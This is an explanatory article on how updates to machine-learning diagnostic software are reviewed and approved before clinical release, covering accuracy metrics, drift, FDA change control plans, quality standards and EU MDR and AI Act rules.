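# Human review of updates to learning diagnostic AI before clinical release

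## Learning diagnostic software and the decision to release an update

Diagnostic software analyses medical data, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a set of blood results, and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Much of this software now uses machine learning. It contains a model, a large set of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs matched the known diagnoses of past patients, rather than rules that a programmer wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices of this kind for the US market by June 2026, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*.

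A developer can retrain such a model on data from more patients, or more recent ones, and get a different version. The version in clinical use is the current model, and the altered version that might replace it is the candidate model. Before the candidate reaches patients, it goes through release review, in which named people look at the evidence about it and approve it, return it for more work or reject it.

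Reviewing a release is a different job from the check a doctor makes on a single result. The FDA's public glossary uses the term "assistive AI" for products that only offer suggestions or information and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist who looks at a spot such a product has marked and dismisses it is correcting one error for one patient. She would struggle to notice that last week's new version raises a third more false alarms across a hundred hospitals. The people who review a release never meet the patients, but they have to find out whether a new version makes errors more common across all the hospitals that use it.

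### Measures of accuracy

Most diagnostic models produce a score, often between 0 and 1. The software reports a case as positive when the score reaches a cut-off called the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software reports as positive, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it reports as negative. The table gives invented results for one model at two thresholds in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

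| Decision threshold | 100 people with the disease | 900 people without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 flagged, 15 missed | 810 cleared, 90 false alarms | 85% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 93 flagged, 7 missed | 720 cleared, 180 false alarms | 93% | 80% |

The model is the same in both rows, but lowering the threshold detects eight more sick people and sends 90 more healthy people for follow-up they don't need.

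Developers use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, to compare models without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The 1,000 people above form 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, and an AUC of 0.92 would mean the model ranks about 82,800 of those pairs correctly. Both rows of the table have the same AUC. A candidate model can therefore have a better AUC than the current model and still do worse in the clinic if the developer sets the wrong threshold.

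### One update from start to finish

The update cycle is unusually well documented for Celsus Mammography, commercial software used in Moscow to check mammograms for signs of breast cancer. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes five tested versions of the software, which served 112 medical facilities through the city's central image archive. Cloud services work in much the same way. Hospitals send their images to a server run by the developer or a health authority, and replacing the model there changes the results for all of them.

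The cycle begins with new cases, which are little use for training until somebody attaches a diagnosis. The biopsy or follow-up that settles what a scan showed may come months later, a delay that Lee, Choi and colleagues call "ground truth lag" in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*. The wording of diagnoses matters too. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, want radiologists to fill in a fixed template instead of writing free text, because differences in reporting style otherwise end up in the training labels.

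The developer then retrains the model, ideally on old and new cases together. González and colleagues point out that data-protection rules may have made some old cases unavailable, or that training on all the cases may require too much computation. In either situation, the developer has to continue training the current model on whatever cases it still has.

A developer can update diagnostic software without training it on new patients. Fibresolve is a cloud-based tool that helps doctors recognise a scarring lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Version 2 added a second model component that also takes in age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer trained this component on the same group of patients as version 1. The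 research team, which included the developer's staff, then ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data, and the two versions agreed on 96.7% of them. Version 2 recognised 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for version 1, a difference of three people out of 83.

Testing needs a reference test set, a collection of cases with trusted diagnoses that the developer keeps out of training. The Moscow set held mammograms from 100 women, half of whom had suspicious findings. Two radiologists with access to earlier images and biopsies had to agree on every case, and tissue analysis confirmed the cancers. To pass, a version needed an AUC of at least 0.81, which was taken from the lower end of the range for radiologists. No accuracy measure could fall more than 10% below the developer's claims.

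Version 0.14.0 failed because its AUC was 0.73, below the pass mark of 0.81. Its sensitivity was 0.62, although the developer had claimed 0.72. A radiologist who examined the outputs had already found two faults that accuracy figures would not have shown. The reports lacked a required "for research purposes only" label, and the software marked findings in colours that are hard to tell apart on the monochrome screens used for mammography. The developer spent a month enlarging the training set and changing the model's design. Version 0.15.0 had an AUC of exactly 0.81 and went into service. Its sensitivity was 0.68, which means it missed 16 of the 50 women with suspicious findings, compared with 19 for version 0.14.0.

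The later versions are more instructive for release review because they could be compared with a current model. Between versions 0.16.0 and 0.17.0, the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.92, while specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.78. On the test set, this meant four more women correctly flagged and four more falsely flagged. Among the 1,000 people in the table above, the same changes would mean eight more sick people found and 72 more false alarms. Version 0.17.0 still met the pass marks. Pass marks of this kind do not settle whether eight extra diagnoses justify 72 extra recalls. People have to decide that, based on how dangerous the disease is and what the follow-up involves.

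The share of the decision that people make depends on how the process is designed. Afdideh and colleagues built a system that sorts every retrained candidate into one of four outcomes: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, or reject. They demonstrated it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the seventh round of retraining, they deliberately mixed in data from another hospital, and the candidate's sensitivity was 0.702, against a fixed reference of 0.723. The loss exceeded the 0.015 that the rules tolerated, so the system referred the candidate to clinicians. The thresholds were only illustrative, but it is plausible to have software clear routine candidates and people review doubtful ones. In Moscow, the checks depended instead on the type of change. Changes to the model's architecture triggered a new accuracy test, whereas corrections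 to the code went in without one while the testers continued monitoring.

Once the reviewers approve the candidate, it goes onto the server and becomes the current model. In 2022 alone, the Moscow facilities sent 423,207 mammography studies to their model.

### Locked models and continuous learning

Very few "learning software" products in clinics change with each patient, although the phrase suggests that they do. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. A locked model always returns the same output for the same input, and its behaviour changes only when the developer releases a new version.

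In continuous learning in the strict sense, by contrast, software alters the model in use automatically, and nobody decides on each change. The field's terms are loose and can mislead. The FDA's glossary lists "adaptive model" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms for continual machine learning, yet it describes changes that developers typically put through a defined validation process. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all FDA scientists, reserve "adaptive" for models that developers retrain in separate, numbered steps. Lee and colleagues use the term "learning medical AI" throughout but state that they neither assume nor advocate real-time learning at the bedside. In practice, then, most of these "learning" products are locked models that somebody replaces from time to time.

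Replacing the model in steps makes release review possible, because reviewers have a fixed version to examine and a set point at which they can reject it. Under continuous learning, the model in use on Friday may differ from the one a reviewer examined on Monday. Ground truth lag also hinders continuous learning, because a model cannot learn from a diagnosis until it arrives, which may be three months later.

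Burgon and colleagues list the usual reasons for starting a new step: a known change in the inputs, a drop in performance, a large amount of new training data, or better technology. They also warn about updating the test cases together with the model. In their worked example, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 between versions only because the new test set is easier.

### Drift

Although a locked model stays the same, it can become less accurate as the patients, equipment or disease patterns at the hospital using it change over time. These changes are called drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), writing on behalf of a working group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, describe the main kinds of drift in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*.

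Covariate drift is a change in the data entering the model, for example because the patients are younger or the scanner is new. In the usual notation, where X stands for the inputs and y for the diagnosis, it is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening study in which a software update to the mammography machines slightly altered the images. The AI model had not changed, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests tripled.

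Concept drift is a change in the link between findings and disease, written P(y|X), so the same findings now go with a different diagnosis. New guidelines can cause it suddenly, for instance by changing the blood-sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. Rotalinti and colleagues call it target drift when a disease becomes more or less common while everything else stays the same, as pneumonia did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

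The distinction matters because retraining is not always the right fix. In the mammography case, the fix was to reset the decision threshold for the new scanner software. In concept drift, the relationship the model learned no longer holds, so the developer has to recalibrate or update the model. The causes are hard to tell apart in practice because they produce much the same fall in accuracy and often act together.

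Drift can be slow, and some measures do not detect it. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review a study of models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million discharge records in Maryland. The models' performance held steady for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. In another study they review, models for acute kidney injury ranked patients about equally well for nine years, but their predicted risks moved away from the rates at which patients developed the condition. A developer who tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this change.

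### How often developers retrain, and what they gain

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct count of retraining. It links 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 to 416 unique devices. Of these, 101 had at least one reported update, a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. Only six devices, under 2% of the total, had reported retraining on new data, with some indication of the amount of data for just three. The most common type of update, reported for 55 devices, added a new prediction task, such as extending wrist fracture software to ankles and elbows.

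Six is probably too low. The makers of another 22 devices described changes to the model in phrases like "additional algorithmic enhancements", which could include retraining, and the count relies on what makers chose to put in public documents. Even if all 22 devices had been retrained, the share would still be under 7%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much accuracy developers might forgo by not retraining their models. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three American hospital centres, then tried each model at the other two. The AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at a new site. Retraining on 5,000 cases from that site raised the AUC in every pairing, by 0.075 on average. The largest gain was for a model from the National Institutes of Health tested at a Boston hospital, where the AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883. Retraining also made the models less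 accurate at the hospital they came from. The experiment shows how much accuracy can depend on whose patients supplied the training data, and I expect that to hold for other kinds of image too. Because it compares different hospitals, it does not measure how quickly a model loses accuracy over time at one hospital.

Few developers retrained their models despite these gains. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to money, because new features help to sell a device, while retraining requires data, computing and expert labelling. At the time, developers also generally had to make a new submission to the FDA for a retrained model. The agency now accepts a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a developer lists future changes and can later make them without a new submission.

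*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found a plan in 43 of them, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The number is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data to April 2026, found 34 devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025 alone. Retraining was among the changes that makers listed most often. A plan permits retraining, but neither count measures how many retrained models have since gone into use.

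## United States rules for changing authorised diagnostic software

A developer that wants to release a candidate model in the United States must first work out whether it needs the FDA's permission. Some changes require a new application. Others fit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has already authorised. For minor changes, the company only has to update its own records.

The rules depend on how the device reached the market. Most diagnostic AI enters through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

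### Deciding whether a change needs an application

For a device with a 510(k), FDA regulations require the maker to submit a new 510(k) before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or any major change to its intended use. This includes improvements, so a more accurate update may still need a new 510(k). The rule for PMA devices is stricter because, with some exceptions, the maker must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is small.

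The FDA's separate guidance for software breaks the 510(k) test into narrower questions. A maker usually needs no new 510(k) if it changed the software only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring it back to its cleared specification. Otherwise, the maker asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, and whether it significantly affects the clinical performance that the intended use depends on. Retraining often meets the second condition, since makers retrain software to change its clinical performance.

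A PCCP adds a step before these questions. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes a flowchart for devices that have one, which comes down to four decisions:

1. Does the plan list this change? If not, go to decision 3.
2. Did the maker carry out the change by the methods in the plan, and did the result reach the performance levels in the plan? If so, the maker records the change and can release it without an application.
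3. Would the change need an application under the ordinary rules? If so, the maker applies and waits for authorisation before releasing it.
4. If not, the maker records the change and the reasoning, and can release it.

If a maker listed a change in its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) but did not follow the agreed methods, it will usually have to apply at decision 3, because a PCCP is only for changes that would otherwise have needed an application. A small bug fix reaches decision 4, and the FDA does not treat it as a departure from the plan.

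Makers without a PCCP start at decision 3. An official explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that these plans are "fully optional". A company that wants to add one to a device already on sale will probably have to submit a new 510(k).

### The legal basis for change control plans

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the agency had already been accepting them for some time. The section, printed in the U.S. Code as *§ 360e–4*, applies to every type of device. Its main effect is that a maker needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change "consistent with" an authorised plan.

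The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't get a weak model onto the market by promising to retrain it later. A changed 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

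The FDA gives the details of predetermined change control plans in non-binding guidance, so a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The FDA issued the first final version in 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The current version keeps the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list much the same topics as the earlier version, including labelling, quality-system duties and a decision flowchart.

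### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical changes are retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or supporting more makes of scanner. The maker may also add some new types of input. The FDA's example is age, one of the inputs added in the second version of Fibresolve.

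Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and normally within its indications for use, which specify the disease and the patients. This rule excludes many new prediction tasks, the most common kind of update in Wu and colleagues' count. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a maker retrains software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, using the same images, so that it also detects collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan did not list it, so the maker has to apply to the FDA.

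In the description, the maker also states how often it expects to update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version or some will get versions adapted to their own patients. It must make clear whether people or software will carry out the updates.

The second part, the modification protocol, contains the methods. It has four components:

- **Data management:** where new cases will come from, how the maker will establish the true diagnoses, and how it will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.
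- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set number of new cases or signs of drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all of which the maker fixes in advance.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the results.

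The FDA wants the maker's performance evaluation to compare a candidate with both the original device and the most recent update. If five updates in a row each lose one percentage point of sensitivity, each will seem only slightly worse than the one before. Only the comparison with the original would show that the fifth is five points worse than the model the FDA examined.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The maker also has to consider the changes together, because a model retrained for a new scanner and then adjusted for a particular group of patients might behave differently from a model with only one of those changes.

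The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and may ask for revisions. If the FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with the plan, the agency can authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Changes to an authorised plan generally need a new submission, so a maker can't simply loosen an acceptance criterion after a disappointing result.

### When a candidate misses its acceptance criteria

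The FDA asks makers to commit in the protocol that, if a candidate fails and they cannot resolve the failure, they will record it and not implement the change.

The one exception is that the maker may repeat the test if it investigates the failure and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan itself. Corrupted image files would presumably qualify. Bad luck with the sample would be much harder to justify, because repeating the test until a candidate passes makes the criterion meaningless. The FDA also asks makers that reuse test cases how they will avoid learning too much about them, which is a risk whenever a maker trains another candidate after a failure.

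Releasing the failed candidate anyway would deviate from the plan. Deviations generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, which prohibits its sale and allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker may instead submit the candidate to the FDA in a new application.

This limits what a release review can decide. Reviewers may turn down a candidate that passed every test, because a maker never has to make the changes its plan permits. If a candidate failed a test, they can't approve it just because they think the shortfall is unimportant. If the sensitivity limit in Afdideh and colleagues' sepsis system had been an acceptance criterion in a PCCP, the clinicians could have investigated the loss of sensitivity, but their approval would not have allowed the maker to release the candidate under the plan.

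### New scanners, then new patients

A hypothetical product looks for brain bleeding on adults' CT scans. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k) for scanners from two manufacturers. Its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists one change, retraining for other manufacturers' CT scanners. The protocol requires two specialist radiologists to agree on the diagnosis in each test case. It also sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance at which a retrained model still counts as no worse than the original. On the new scanners, neither sensitivity nor specificity may be more than three percentage points below the original model's.

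| Proposed change | In the plan? | Protocol followed? | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain for a third manufacturer's scanners | Yes | Yes | Record it, update the labelling and release |
| The same, but one radiologist settles each diagnosis | Yes | No | Very probably submit a new 510(k) |
| Retrain to read MRI scans | No | Not applicable | Submit a new 510(k) |
| Extend the software to children | No | Not applicable | Submit a new 510(k) |
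| Fix a crash without altering any results | No | Not applicable | Record it and release |

In the first row, the original model has a sensitivity of 90%, and the candidate reaches 91% on the new scanners. The candidate's specificity is one point lower than the original's, and there are enough test cases to rule out a loss of more than three points. The candidate passes, and people at the company approve it under the quality system. The FDA does not examine it before release.

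The FDA agrees to a method as well as a goal, so a company that makes the change it promised may still need a new application, as in the second row. One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is a close parallel. The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrained it for a group of patients named in the plan, but needed a new application because it had to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the truth about each case). A different standard can make a candidate look better simply because the diagnoses it is tested against are less reliable.

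MRI is a new kind of image that the plan did not mention. In a case about skin-lesion software, the FDA treats a thermographic camera the same way. The plan in that case covered only phones and tablets with suitable ordinary cameras.

Children are outside the population for which the FDA cleared the product. Even if a candidate were as accurate in children as in adults, the company would still have to apply, because a PCCP cannot take a device beyond its intended use. A PCCP can cover improvements for a group within the authorised population. For example, if the company originally had too few scans from adults who had undergone brain surgery, it could have listed retraining for those patients in its plan and released the improved version once it had enough data. Without that listing, it would need an application to claim better performance in that group. The FDA also requires an application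 in a case about shoulder ultrasound, where the maker wants to advertise an improvement in some of the children whom the device already covers.

In the new 510(k) for children, the company cannot use the version with the scanner update as its predicate, because Section 515C allows only the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, a company could make a series of small changes on its own authority, and then it or a competitor could use the result as the standard for a new product. The application should still summarise the scanner update so that the FDA knows how the device now performs, although the agency does not intend to review it again. If the company wants to keep updating the new version this way, it must also include a plan in the application.

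### What the maker must tell users

A radiologist usually cannot directly see that the model she uses has changed, so she depends on the maker to tell her. Device regulations require adequate directions for use. False or misleading labelling makes a device misbranded, whether or not the maker has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Section 515C also allows the FDA to require labelling as part of such a plan.

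The FDA recommends, but does not require, that the labelling explain that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may alter its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the maker made the change and how well the device now performs. It should also cover the training and test data, and how users will hear about updates. It should not describe planned changes before the maker has made them, because a hospital might assume, for example, that its version already supports a new scanner.

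The FDA also asks makers to consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update, or to opt out of the update. Opting out is harder to offer in a cloud service that runs one model for every hospital, since the maker would have to keep the old version running too.

Patients and researchers depend on the public summary of the authorisation. The FDA recommends that it include the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. That list has no separate item for whether people or software approve new versions. Makers may also leave out trade secrets. A summary that follows the recommendations can therefore still leave outsiders unsure who decides on a release.

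### Quality-system duties

A PCCP removes the need for an application, but the maker must still follow the quality-system rules, which govern how a company designs, tests and changes its products. Since 2 February 2026, these rules have been set out in the Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced most of the FDA's older requirements with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device companies. The regulation makes this standard, which companies in many countries adopt voluntarily, binding in the United States.

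Under ISO 13485, a maker must review a design change, verify it, validate it where appropriate, and approve it before implementing it. Verification means checking that the software meets its written specification. For a candidate model, this could include confirming that it reads the right image formats and returns a score for every scan. Validation means checking that the device works for its intended use, which for diagnostic software involves testing it on cases that represent the patients it will be used on. The maker must plan the validation, including acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size.

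The review must cover the effects on products that customers already have and reassess the maker's earlier risk analysis. The maker keeps records of the review, and the standard's rules on releasing products require it to record who authorised the release.

The rule change weakened the requirement for independence in design reviews. The old regulation required each review to include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions involved and other specialists, but does not require an independent person. A company that wants someone other than the model's developers in its release review now has to write that into its own procedures. This would be wise, because people who have spent months on a candidate are likely to miss reasons to reject it.

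Two other standards add detail. Neither is binding in itself, but the FDA recognises both, and makers can cite them in applications as evidence of good practice.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into three safety classes by the harm a failure could cause, and requires more documentation for the higher classes. Before changing released software, the maker must evaluate and approve a change request. The maker must then repeat any tests the change might have affected, and record which version it released and how it built that version. For a retrained model, a useful record would include the training data and settings, because the program code may be identical in both versions. The standard dates from 2006 and has no specific rules for retraining. It also excludes validation and final release of the medical device, even when the device consists entirely of software,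 so a company could follow it fully without doing a complete release review.

ISO 14971 covers risk, which it defines as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Suppose the CT candidate finds more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The maker would list the ways a false alarm could hurt someone, for instance by delaying the reading of another patient's scan, and estimate how often each would happen and how serious it would be. It would compare the results with limits it had set beforehand, reduce the risk where necessary, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable given the benefit. People with the appropriate authority must review this work before the product goes on sale. The FDA advises makers to use their risk-management process when they write a modification protocol, and refers them to a companion document on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

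The FDA can also refuse a PCCP because the company's quality system is poor. It must refuse a PCCP in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing methods or controls do not meet the rules. For a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if such failings are likely to present a serious risk to health.

### Whether a person must approve each update

No US rule explicitly requires a person to approve every new version of a diagnostic model. The sources differ in legal force and in what they require.

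| Source | Legal force | Approval of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C | Statute | Not mentioned |
| Quality Management System Regulation, with ISO 13485 | Binding regulation | The maker approves each design change before implementing it |
| FDA guidance on PCCPs | Recommendation | The maker states whether updates are manual or automatic |
| An authorised PCCP | Binding on its holder | Any approval steps written into the plan |
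| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard | The maker approves a request to change released software |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | People with authority review the risk work before sale |

Ordinarily, a developer retrains a locked model and releases it as a new version. The quality-system regulation requires the developer to approve this change, so a person at the company has to approve it on the company's behalf. The regulation does not require that person to be a doctor, or to look at any particular evidence beyond the review, verification and validation.

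The FDA calls updates "manual" when they include steps that need "human input, action, review, and/or decision-making". An update could therefore count as manual just because an engineer starts the installation. A plan that describes its updates as manual may involve a careful release review or almost none.

The FDA defines automatic updates as changes that software implements without those human steps, and equates them with continuous learning. The guidance covers such updates. An FDA official confirmed this in the FDA webinar, and StarFish Medical, a device design company, reads the 2025 version the same way. The agency has not promised to authorise automatic updates, but it will consider each plan on its benefits and risks. It suggests that makers set "guardrails" limiting how far these updates can go, and urges makers to discuss their ideas with its staff before applying.

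Automatic updating is hard to reconcile with a regulation that requires the maker to approve every design change in advance. On one interpretation, people approve the updating procedure and its limits, and every version the software produces within those limits is part of the approved design. On the other, new settings that alter patients' diagnoses are themselves a design change, and somebody has to approve each set. The FDA does not choose between these interpretations in its guidance, but it does say that changes under a PCCP must comply with the quality-system rules, including those on review and approval. The first interpretation seems more likely to be right, because otherwise the FDA would be inviting makers to submit plans that its own regulation forbids. A company that intends to rely on it would still be sensible to settle the question with the agency first.

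A maker that writes approval by two radiologists into the modification protocol of its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must obtain that approval for every update under the plan. Releasing an update without it would be a deviation from the plan, with the same legal consequences as releasing one that failed its tests. The most reliable way to make human review compulsory under current US law is therefore to include it in the PCCP, together with what the reviewers must examine.

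News coverage can confuse automatic updating with updating without a new application. *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (Yesil Science, August 2026) called MIM Contour, GE HealthCare's software for planning cancer treatment, "self-updating". The article's summary describes AI that can evolve without making developers "restart the bureaucratic clock". Any predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows this, even one that requires a committee to approve every version. "Automatic" can also refer only to installation, as when people approve a version and a server installs it overnight the following week.

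The FDA has begun to consider new rules for devices that use generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper and invited views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence here concerns the device's role in a patient's care, so a device could score low on it because a doctor checks every result, and still receive new versions that nobody had reviewed.

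## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries

In the European Union, a company that wants to update diagnostic software usually deals with a notified body instead of a government agency. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that EU countries designate to assess medical devices. A maker chooses one and pays it to carry out a conformity assessment, in which it checks the device and the maker's quality system against the law. If the device passes, the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

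Two EU laws determine whether a retrained model must go back to the notified body. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies, and a separate regulation sets similar rules for laboratory tests. The AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, will add duties for most diagnostic AI in August 2028. The two laws set different tests for updates, so makers will have to check each new version against both.

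### Updates under the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions normally falls into Class IIa or higher (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). For these classes, a notified body must be involved.

The maker must tell its notified body about any planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body also issues a certificate for the design and must approve any later change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. It decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Most diagnostic AI is in the middle classes, where the notified body examines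 the technical files of a sample of devices. Makers of these products rely heavily on their notified body's procedure for reporting changes.

People in the industry usually call a change that needs the notified body's attention a "significant change". The most detailed official guidance on that term is about whether a device certified under the EU's older directives may stay on sale during the move to the MDR. But it has a flowchart and worked examples for software, and makers often borrow it.

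In the United States, the maker of the hypothetical brain-bleed software discussed earlier could retrain the model for a third manufacturer's scanners and release it under its change control plan (PCCP). The EU's MDR does not provide for such plans. Because retraining for new scanners could affect performance, the maker would have to expect its notified body to examine the change. Freyer and colleagues argue that the cost and paperwork of new assessments often lead makers to sell models they never retrain.

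### Updates under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's summary of official guidance, this includes all software in Class IIa and above, but not qualifying software that a hospital makes for its own use. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

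An update needs a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the product has gone on sale that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Extending the brain-bleed software to children would modify its purpose. Retraining it on poorly labelled scans could affect its compliance.

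*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points to general EU product guidance under which, in the new assessment, a maker does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications, and so do not require a new conformity assessment, if the maker determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

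The exception may not help most diagnostic software. Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which locked models do not do. But the developer of a locked model can rely on the definition in Article 3(23). Under that definition, retraining planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whether or not the software learns by itself. The law firm King & Spalding also summarises the official guidance without limiting it to software that adapts automatically.

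A hospital can also make a substantial modification, in which case it becomes the "provider" of the modified system and takes over the maker's duties. CERRE describes a hypothetical company that uses AI to rank job applicants and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's own settings page. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE treats this as a grey area, and the same would be true of a hospital that lowered the decision threshold of its diagnostic software. A maker can spare its customers this problem by having a range of thresholds assessed at the outset.

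### How the two tests differ

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which EU countries' device authorities agree on guidance, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board addressed the overlap in a joint document in June 2025. OpenRegulatory's summary of the document describes "substantial modification" as a concept specific to the AI Act that does not automatically match a significant change under the MDR. The summary advises makers to apply both tests to every change to the model, data, architecture or intended purpose.

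The tests can give different results because the laws protect against different things. If the maker of the brain-bleed software retrains it on scans almost entirely from men, and its overall sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a notified body looking for a loss of performance might see nothing wrong. But the AI Act also requires the training data to represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software, so the same update could make the system noncompliant. Conversely, a new image viewer might make scans harder to read, and so matter under the MDR, without changing the AI system.

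The MDR and the AI Act also treat planned changes differently. The MDR test depends on what a change could do to the device. Under the AI Act, it also matters whether the maker planned the change, so if two companies released identical updates, only one might need a new assessment. CERRE describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the maker. A broad scope means more work before the product goes on sale and less afterwards. This also gives makers a reason to describe future changes as loosely as the notified body will accept, which would weaken the assessment.

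The 2025 guidance narrows this difference. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), it advises that changes the maker determined in advance and the notified body assessed should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. A maker with a careful plan can therefore argue under either law that an update needs no new assessment. But the guidance is not binding, and a notified body that wants to examine the update can point out that the MDR itself contains no such rule.

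It is still unclear how much an update must alter a model before it "affects" compliance. Almost any retraining shifts accuracy a little for some group of patients. CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance between demographic groups. CERRE leaves open whether this change is substantial. It suggests that a change in performance, bias or robustness should have to be significant, and that numerical thresholds could help where feasible. The Commission must issue guidelines on this question, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

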